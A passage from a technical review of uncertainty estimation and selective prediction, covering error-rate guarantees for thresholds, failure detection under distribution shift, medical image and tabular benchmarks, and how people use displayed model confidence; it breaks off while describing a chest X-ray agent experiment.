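The first two rows mostly show how cautious SC-D is. All four models had an overall error rate below 20% on ARC-Challenge, and three of them did on CommonsenseQA, so in those cases accepting every answer would have met the limit. TriviaQA is more informative, and there the guarantee lowered SC-D's acceptance rate by at least 16 percentage points compared with LEC. Learn then Test, which uses a confidence bound, accepted more answers than SC-D in 51 of 60 settings and has a stronger guarantee, so SC-D is hard to recommend at present.

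The SC-D results also show that a limit on the average error rate hides bad individual predictions. With one model on CommonsenseQA, loosening the first cut-off added about 10 answers per 100 questions. 23% of the added answers were wrong, but the overall error rate was still only 7.8%.

Lower limits sharply reduce the share of answers accepted. At a limit of 5% on CommonsenseQA, LEC accepted 20.3% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, 33.4% from Llama 3.1 8B and 50.7% from Qwen2.5-7B. Wang, Aniri and colleagues also paired each Qwen model with Llama, which received the questions the Qwen model was unsure about. The pairs accepted 33.9% and 51.0%, hardly more than the better model of each pair alone. The benefit is that the 3B model handled about half of the questions its pair accepted. The developer has to set both cut-offs together, because setting them separately made the pair exceed the limit.

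These limits apply to errors as the grader defines them. On TriviaQA, Wang, Aniri and colleagues count an answer as right if its similarity score with the reference answer is at least 0.6. A 5% limit means at most 5% of accepted answers score below 0.6, which is not quite the same as being false.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) reports accepting 46% of answers to questions about a passage and 59% of answers to medical questions at a limit of 15%. These figures deserve little weight because the rule as printed accepts nothing at such a limit when all scores are distinct. The acceptance and error rates for the medical questions would also require an error AUROC of at least roughly 0.84, but the paper gives 0.75 and 0.78.

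Harder tasks often have no usable cut-off. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. The most efficient of three confidence bounds gave a cut-off for only 80 combinations, none of which exceeded its limit on the test data.

### How a threshold goes wrong in use

A cut-off applies to only one version of a model. An update can change the scale of the confidence scores, as in the example where 95% became 99.7%, or it can change which questions the model gets wrong. The developer should run every new version on the calibration set and choose the cut-off again. The developer can reuse class labels but has to grade the new version's free-text answers. If the developer also uses the calibration set to pick the best version, choosing the final cut-off requires fresh cases. A sudden change in the acceptance rate is a useful warning that requires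 no labels, though errors can also increase without such a change.

New kinds of input can also push the error rate over its limit. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset to keep the error rate within 10%, then applied them to another, where the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests. These tests were harsh because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data. In a milder test that split datasets by date or source document, fixed cut-offs exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases. Kotte also tested cut-offs that change after every outcome. As printed, the update rule makes the cut-off stricter after a right answer and looser after a wrong one, so the results are weak evidence about adaptive cut-offs in general.

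A single cut-off can defer far more cases in one group than in another. In the mammography example, the classifier was less accurate on dense breasts, so women with dense breasts would probably wait for a second reading more often. If the error probabilities are accurate in both groups, Chow's rule justifies the difference. If the classifier is merely underconfident about dense breasts, the extra waiting is unnecessary. The hospital can check which is true by comparing error rates just above and just below the cut-off in each group.

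A group can also have the opposite problem, too many accepted errors, and a good average can hide it, as it can for interval coverage. A separate cut-off for each group would fix this but would need more labels, because the same observed error rate gives a higher upper bound when there are fewer cases. An observed rate of 3.3% gives an upper bound of 4.8% with 600 cases (20 errors) and 10.1% with 60 cases (2 errors).

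Reviewers may also be unable to keep up. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers cases where the limit is how fast people can process deferred cases. Suppose 1,000 cases like those in the first table arrive every day and the cut-off defers 400, but reviewers can handle only 200, so the backlog grows by 200 cases a day. If the hospital defers only the 200 most uncertain cases instead, the observed error rate rises to 5.0% and the upper bound to 6.5%, so it can no longer promise to stay under 5%. The hospital can also use the table to estimate the value of adding reviewers. The model is wrong on 12 of the next 100 most uncertain cases, so reviewing them would cost 500 and prevent errors costing 1,200.

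Finally, the hospital needs to know whether the withheld predictions were right. Reviewers often record only their own conclusion, and nobody compares it with the model's. The hospital can then tell when the cut-off is too loose but not when it is too strict, so the cut-off tends only to tighten. Kotte proves that if outcomes are known only for accepted cases and the data may change in any way, no method that ever accepts anything can guarantee the limit. With outcomes for all cases, a monitoring method stayed within the limit in all 16 tests on new datasets. On other data where the limit was achievable, it accepted 65% to 97% of cases.

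Accepted predictions can lack outcomes too, because nobody checks them. A hospital can store the model's prediction next to the reviewer's conclusion for every deferred case, and send a random sample of accepted cases for review. If it reviews 200 of 10,000 accepted cases and finds 4 errors, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases is about 4.5%.

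## Comparing the methods on familiar and shifted inputs

Researchers who propose an uncertainty score usually choose the datasets for testing it, and most of their test cases come from the same source as the training data. A few larger studies have run many scores on the same cases, including cases that differ from the training data, to see which scores find the most errors and whether uncertainty rises when accuracy falls. In the broadest of these studies, no published method consistently beat softmax confidence, and every score missed many errors when the inputs differed greatly from the training data.

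### Changed appearance, new subtypes and new classes

Whether a classifier can still be right after a shift depends on the kind of shift. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that tells apes from bears. Blurring a photograph of a familiar kind of ape changes its appearance, but "ape" is still the right answer. "Ape" is also right for an ape species missing from the training set, which is a new subtype. A meerkat belongs to a new class, so both available answers are wrong. A house number is also a new class, but it should be easier to notice because the whole scene is different.

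Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs from a different source, which is a different task from finding wrong predictions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 X-rays come from a hospital's old scanner and 100 from a new one, and a classifier gets 5% of the old scanner's images wrong and 10% of the new one's. If a detector flags exactly the 100 images from the new scanner, the classifier is right about 90 of them, and the detector misses 45 of the 55 errors. As an uncertainty score, it has an error AUROC of only 0.54. If the 100 images instead show a body part for which the classifier has no label, all 100 predictions are wrong, and the same detector has an error AUROC of 0.84.

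Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers set out to find a classifier's errors but test only whether a score picks out images from another dataset. That test penalises a score for giving high uncertainty to a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

Scores taken from a classifier are also unreliable at recognising unusual inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Softmax confidence, by contrast, measures doubt about the label, so an ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal can score as more unusual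 than a photograph of a kettle that the classifier confidently labels a cat.

Larger networks had the same weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each collection of unusual images, fitted a linear classifier to distinguish those images from familiar ones by their features. Even though the classifier was fitted on the unusual images, it could not cleanly separate the harder collections. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of unusual input to expect can't choose them in advance.

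One response is to use two scores with separate thresholds, the first to reject unusual inputs and the second to reject doubtful predictions among the rest. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that this helped considerably when the unusual images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. They calculated their measures using the best pair of thresholds for the test labels, so adding a second threshold could never make the result worse. Part of the reported gain may therefore disappear when a developer has to set both thresholds in advance.

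### The 2019 study of calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of methods on shifted data, covering plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational networks, ensembles of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They also tested the methods on handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, in which they randomly replaced a growing share of the categorical values.

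Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images, but its calibration error rose sharply on distorted ones. This happens because the temperature is fitted to match the model's confidence to its accuracy on familiar data and is not adjusted when accuracy falls. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction.

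Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters per layer did no better than the ordinary one on strongly distorted images, so the gain did not come from size alone. On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles gave predictions with consistently higher entropy for new topics than for familiar ones.

The exception was the handwritten digits, where the variational network had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images but did best under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues found variational networks hard to get working on larger tasks. A method that performs best on a small, simple dataset may therefore not do so elsewhere.

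Their main measures were calibration error and the Brier score, so the study only partly shows which method ranks errors best.

### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues tested the ranking of errors in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on familiar images and on several kinds of shift:

| Training images | Shifts in the test images |
|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals photographed by automatic cameras | New camera locations; animals held out of training |
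| BREEDS: ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes | New subtypes |
| CAMELYON: tissue samples from lymph nodes | New hospitals |
| CIFAR-100 | New subtypes; 15 kinds of corruption; images from other datasets |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 kinds of corruption; images from other datasets |
| SVHN: photographed house numbers | Digits held out of training; images from other datasets |

The comparison covered 13 scores from research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against one another. Three used a single pass (softmax confidence, entropy and the largest logit), and five came from 50 passes with dropout. ConfidNet trains an additional network to predict the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers changes the training loss so that the classifier can reserve part of its probability instead of assigning it to a class. This produced two scores, the reserved share and this classifier's softmax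 confidence averaged over dropout passes. A method by DeVries and Taylor trains a separate confidence output. The last score was Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features of a vision transformer.

The main measure was AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all acceptance rates. The table gives it in percent for classifiers based on convolutional networks.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Softmax averaged over dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers (held-back share) | DeVries and Taylor |
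|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, familiar cameras | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Animals, new cameras | 7.0 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Tissue, new hospitals | 14.3 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 21.8 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| House numbers given to a CIFAR-100 classifier | 53.3 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 61.7 |

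Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the published methods beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures, though some beat it on individual tests. ConfidNet did better than softmax confidence on the tissue samples, at both familiar and new hospitals, but had about twice its AURC on the animal photographs. Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of the five at familiar hospitals, so a developer who tested only there would have chosen it, but it had the second highest at new ones. Results on the tissue samples varied a lot between training runs, however.

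"Softmax confidence" in the conclusion also covers two scores, the plain version and the average over dropout passes. Which is better depends on the network. Averaging helped in most of the tests in the table, but with a vision transformer at new hospitals it worsened the AURC from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Results for Mahalanobis distance illustrate that detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting wrong predictions. With vision transformers, it had a lower (better) AURC than softmax confidence in most tests on new classes, such as 18.5% against 20.8% when a CIFAR-10 classifier received photographs from TinyImageNet. It did worse than softmax confidence in all six tests on changed appearance or new subtypes, such as 15.9% against 10.5% on the new subtypes in BREEDS. AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so differences between the trained classifiers may explain part of these gaps.

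FD-Shifts also tested whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. If it does, disagreement between dropout passes should do relatively well on unfamiliar inputs, and average entropy on familiar ones. Average entropy generally did better on familiar images, but disagreement did not outperform it on shifted ones. The benchmark did not include deep ensembles, so its results don't contradict the study by Ovadia and colleagues, where ensembles did best.

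### How rounding can spoil softmax confidence

Jaeger and colleagues found by accident that many comparisons had underrated softmax confidence. They stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, which made the error ranking much worse. Returning to the standard 32 bits did not fully fix the ranking.

This happens because a 32-bit number can't represent every value just below 1. With two classes, any prediction whose logits differ by more than about 17 gets a confidence of exactly 1. Predictions with differences of 18 and 30 therefore tie, although the second is much more certain. With 64-bit numbers, confidence rounds to 1 only when the difference exceeds about 37.

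| Precision | CIFAR-10 predictions affected by rounding | Error AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 0.69 | 0.76% |
| 32-bit | 82% | 0.86 | 0.35% |
| 64-bit | 2% | 0.95 | 0.10% |

These results are for a vision transformer that was right on 98.8% of the images. Rounding affects less confident networks less. The convolutional network's error AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.94 at both 32 and 64 bits. A new score tested on an accurate vision transformer could therefore appear to beat softmax confidence by nine percentage points just because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax.

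### What later tests changed

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence, this time on medical images without a deliberate shift. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023), Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger added shifts to four biomedical tasks: chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. Softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes did best overall. Compared with plain softmax confidence, it lowered the AURC in eight of 13 tests, raised it in one and made no difference in the four on skin lesions.

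The size of the shift mattered far more than the choice of confidence score. On skin lesions, softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.5% for familiar images, 0.8% for images from new clinics and 49.3% for new lesion subtypes. Even the best score had an AURC of 45.5% on the new subtypes. Some benign lesions in that group had the rough skin and irregular shapes of malignant lesions in the training data, so the classifier could misclassify them with high confidence.

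Bungert and colleagues also found that the same method could do well under one version of a shift and poorly under another, a difference that is hidden when results are averaged over hospitals or corruptions. The method by DeVries and Taylor beat all the others on skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on those from Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout made results worse when the researchers darkened the images and better when they brightened them.

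The plain softmax score is itself sometimes faulty. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) examined 84 ImageNet classifiers and found many whose confidence ranked errors much worse than their accuracy would suggest. The remedy is to divide the logits by their overall size and use the largest result as the confidence:

$$c=\frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_{k}|z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Here $z_k$ are the logits and $p$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The correction removed the problem, even under shift. A corrected classifier's performance at selective prediction depended almost entirely on its accuracy. A developer can apply the correction without retraining, so it belongs in any comparison as a second baseline.

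The flaws that Traub and colleagues found in AURC make FD-Shifts' exact ranking of the scores less certain than its finding that no score wins consistently. The FD-Shifts results also predate CANARY, which combines softmax confidence with leftover features and improved slightly on softmax confidence under shift. Despite its name, Gogulapati's ShiftGuard is not evidence about shift.

Confidence can also completely fail to separate right predictions from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models under increasingly severe distortions such as cloud and blur. On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy among the rest. As the distortion grew, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning the withheld predictions were right more often than the accepted ones. The excess AURC rose from 0.038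 to 0.187. Lower accuracy may explain some of that rise but not the negative gain.

### Medical questions about images

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can be used to identify the errors of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave 12 models 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of medical image, and compared eight uncertainty scores. Three scores used token probabilities, and five compared or combined ten sampled answers. The newest scores used a separate language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then measured how widely the answers were spread.

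Across the 96 combinations of model and score, the error AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best scores for 11 of the 12 models, although it needs only one answer. For several of those models, it was one of the worst calibrated scores. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Error AUROC: probability of the letter | Error AUROC: semantic entropy | Accuracy after replacing the right option |
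|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 31.4% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 30.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 6.4% |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 8.2% |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.6% |

The scores tended to be weakest where the models were least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69.3% of questions about MRI scans correctly, and the scores also did best there. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, it answered 34.2% and 32.3% correctly, and no score had an AUROC above about 0.60. Other models followed this pattern less consistently. For Molmo-7B, the probability of the answer letter tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the image types where the model was more accurate.

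Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because no score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Suppose every question has four options, and the model either knows the answer or picks one at random. At an accuracy of 32.3%, it knows the answer to about one question in ten. A score that perfectly identified the questions the model knew would have an error AUROC of 0.65. At an accuracy of 69.3%, the same score would reach 0.93. The real questions had two to five options, so these limits are rough. They suggest that the scores were not far below the best possible on the hardest images, and that a hospital working with such images needs to improve the model more than the score.

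Fazla and colleagues then added "None of the options is correct" to the questions, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points when it was an extra wrong choice and by 12.3 to 32.7 points when it replaced the right option. Average uncertainty hardly changed, and for some combinations of model and score it fell. The models usually chose another listed option about as confidently as they had chosen their original answer. A clinic therefore could not rely on rising uncertainty to reveal badly formed questions.

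Uncertainty on the original question was more useful for predicting which right answers would become wrong. When the researchers added the extra option, 25% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's right answers became wrong, and the probability of the letter predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.80. When they replaced the right option, 60% became wrong, and the AUROC was 0.65. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.63. An answer with a close rival is easier to displace, so low confidence can identify fragile answers even if it doesn't react when the question changes. But an AUROC of 0.65 is too low to trust for a single answer, and 12 of the 96 combinations predicted changes after the replacement about as well as chance or worse.

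GPT-4.1-Mini, the only proprietary model in the study, dates from 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The test in which the right answer is missing is still easy to repeat on any model.

### Shift in tables of data

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested uncertainty scores on models that use tabular hospital records to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. They multiplied one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a wrong unit might, and checked whether the scores separated the altered records from the originals. For most models, the scores did worse than guessing, and larger multipliers made them worse still.

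Logistic regression shows how an extreme input can produce a confident prediction. A measurement with a weight of 0.5 and a standardised value of 1 adds 0.5 to the logit. If that value is multiplied by 1,000, it adds 500, which pushes the predicted probability to almost exactly 1. Many neural networks also extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so an impossible blood pressure can make their predictions very confident too.

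Realistic changes were also hard to detect. Ulmer and colleagues left groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and then tried to recognise them by the uncertainty of the predictions, but only newborns stood out. Two simple models of the inputs did better on corrupted values and on records from another source, but they also missed most of the patient groups.

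The strongest models for tables are now often prior-fitted networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which their developers train on millions of artificial datasets. The user supplies a complete training table and the new rows, and the network predicts in one pass without further training. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with boosted decision trees on 112 datasets. The new models predicted better, but their conformal prediction sets had lower conditional coverage, meaning coverage for particular kinds of case rather than on average. The test data were ordinary, so the weakness exists even without a shift.

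Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied shift in these networks directly. Their method, CALD, raises an alarm for a whole batch of 128 cases rather than for one prediction:

1. The developer sets aside a small labelled group of familiar cases, called anchors.
2. For each batch, the program briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay right on the anchors while changing its answers on the batch.
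3. If the batch resembles the familiar data, the two goals conflict and the loss on the anchors stays high. If the batch is different, the network can meet both goals and the loss falls.
4. The program compares the loss on the anchors with the losses from 50 familiar batches, and raises an alarm if it is among the lowest 5%.

If the settings are fixed beforehand, the false-alarm rate on familiar batches is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. That guarantee doesn't cover harmless shifts, so Nguyen and colleagues tested these separately. They used 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the average results for CALD and three of its 15 competitors over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

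| Method | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |

Softmax confidence caught as many harmful shifts as the better version of CALD, but raised more false alarms. The two distances raised an alarm for most harmless shifts. CALD had an advantage because the researchers used known shifted data to choose its learning rate for each dataset, though a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection. The cutoff between harmful and harmless shifts also matters, because two shifts classed as harmless lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, which a hospital might well want to know about.

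No method that uses only the inputs can reliably tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Harm depends on whether more cases now fall in regions where the model makes mistakes, and the inputs alone don't show where those regions are. CALD also can't detect a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same, such as after a new treatment is introduced.

A shift can make a task easier, so a drop in uncertainty is not always an error. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that an ensemble's total uncertainty on the Adult income dataset fell from 0.293 to 0.277 under shift. In the version of that dataset used by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. Judging whether a change in uncertainty is right therefore requires comparing uncertainty with accuracy on the same cases.

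### Checks before using a score on new data

A tester needs some labelled cases from the place where the model will be used. With 300 such cases and 60 errors among them, an error AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, which is enough to detect a score that has stopped working. The tester can then run these checks:

1. **Start with softmax confidence.** Compute it at 64-bit precision, and add the version with normalised logits. A more expensive score has to beat both on the same predictions.
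2. **Fit and test on different people.** *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) has a suitable design. The researchers fitted combined scores on 3,080 patients, then tested them on 3,081 other patients and at outside hospitals. No patient should contribute images to both halves.
3. **Rank cases within each hospital.** Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 cases each, with error rates of 5% and 40%. A score that only identifies the hospital has an error AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled cases and 0.5 within each hospital. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) avoids this by ranking outlines of organs in MRI scans separately for each site.
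4. **Report each shift separately.** Darker and brighter images need their own results, as do new subtypes and new classes.
5. **Withhold predictions at the intended rate.** If the model will defer 10% of cases, check that accuracy among the other 90% is higher than before. Then apply the threshold chosen on the old data and count how many new cases it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
6. **Include cases with no right answer.** Give a classifier images from outside its classes, and remove the right option from some multiple-choice questions. If uncertainty doesn't rise, such inputs need a separate check.
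7. **Test any alarm for unusual inputs on harmless changes too.** An alarm that goes off for every new scanner will soon be ignored, even if it also catches every harmful shift.

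## Giving the estimate to a person or a software agent

A score that passes all these checks can still fail to improve decisions. Suppose a model is confident on four fifths of its cases and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. Alone, it is right 88% of the time. If a reader takes over the less confident cases and gets 85% of them right, the total rises to 93%. With the same score, a reader who gets 60% of them right leaves the total at 88%, and one who gets 50% right lowers it to 86%.

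Even a capable reader may ignore or misread the score, or may already know which cases are hard. For example, a radiologist who repeats every blurred scan learns nothing from a score that rises with blur.

The outcomes to measure are the joint error rate (the share of final decisions that are wrong) and the workload, both with and without the estimate. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* shows how to count wrong final decisions, though the system it studied did not display uncertainty. The system's advice led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points.

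Trust ratings are no substitute for checking whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they see its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines on MRI scans. Showing them the model's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut the review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Both changes could occur without the physicians catching more of the model's mistakes.

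### Displayed confidence and reliance

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, received information from a model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence.

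Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on the model about equally at every level. This held even when participants had to decide without seeing the prediction itself. But seeing the confidence did not make their final predictions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, even the lowest. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

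People also weigh a recommendation against their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people had first disagreed with the AI. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds that they would switch to the AI's by about 42%, after allowing for who was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did.

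With enough feedback, people can learn to correct a miscalibrated score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each. On each trial, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. They could not solve the task by eye, so they had to rely on the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time, and someone who used its confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of answers correctly.

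| Reported confidence | Best cut-off for accepting | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with the standard ones. When the score was reversed, so that it was higher when the AI was wrong, 44% of the group failed to learn it, compared with less than 15% of each other group. For users who get regular feedback, error ranking may therefore matter more than calibration. But a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, and real scores separate right predictions from wrong ones far less cleanly than these did.

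A model's confidence can also affect users' confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI had expressed, even after the AI was no longer present. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### What readers infer from a language model's wording

Most users of language models see no confidence score and have to judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about whether answers are right these users lose, in a study with 301 participants. In the first part, participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The table compares the error AUROC of their estimates with that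 of the model's internal confidence, which participants could not see.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In the second part, the explanations varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the opening expressed more certainty, as they should be, but also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

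Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. These models are old, and newer ones may word their answers differently, but people would still need knowledge of the subject to correct a doubtful answer.

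Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The other groups saw uncertainty for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or as red shading on individual words.

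Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw a score for each reasoning step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays used different uncertainty scores (token probabilities for words, stated confidence for the other two), so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences.

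### Prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people and three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set of labels, which is longer when the model is less certain. The top-three lists and the conformal sets contained the right label about equally often.

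People shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three fixed labels, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, and more accurate than people working alone, by 0.8 to 1.0. They were not consistently faster. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels, but the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, so accepting it automatically would have produced fewer errors than either display. The model alone was also more accurate than the assisted people on the names task. Participants didn't see the order of the labels or their probabilities, so they couldn't simply choose the model's top label.

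Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 classes. Most of the photographs were heavily blurred or covered in artificial snow or frost. Averaged over all the images, people were 41% accurate without predictions, 63% with the model's top label, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal sets.

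These averages hide large differences. On corrupted images that were easy for the model, people got 90% right when shown the top label, 86% with the top ten and 80% with conformal sets. The model's top label was right for all of these images, so additional labels could only distract. The table shows the results for corrupted images that were hard for the model.

| Display | Shorter sets: display contains the right label | Shorter sets: people's accuracy | Longer sets: display contains the right label | Longer sets: people's accuracy |
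|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten labels | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The shorter sets had about 30 labels on average and the longer ones about 91. For images with longer sets, people did no better with a conformal set than with no help, and the top-ten list lowered their accuracy by 22 percentage points. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases. For images with shorter sets, the sets nearly doubled accuracy, so withholding them would have been a mistake. The advantage of the sets also depends on their containing the right label, which conformal prediction does not guarantee for corrupted images.

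### The chest-radiograph agent

A software agent may also use the estimate. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. They ran it 30 times per image with Monte Carlo dropout and used the spread of the outputs as an uncertainty score. Ranking predictions by confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting errors. Adding the dropout spread raised it to 0.77, a gain of 0.023 before rounding (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033).

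They then passed 500 cases to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For each finding, the agent had to accept the classifier's prediction or escalate, for example by ordering a radiologist's second reading or a CT scan. The experiment crossed two choices, giving four versions of every case:

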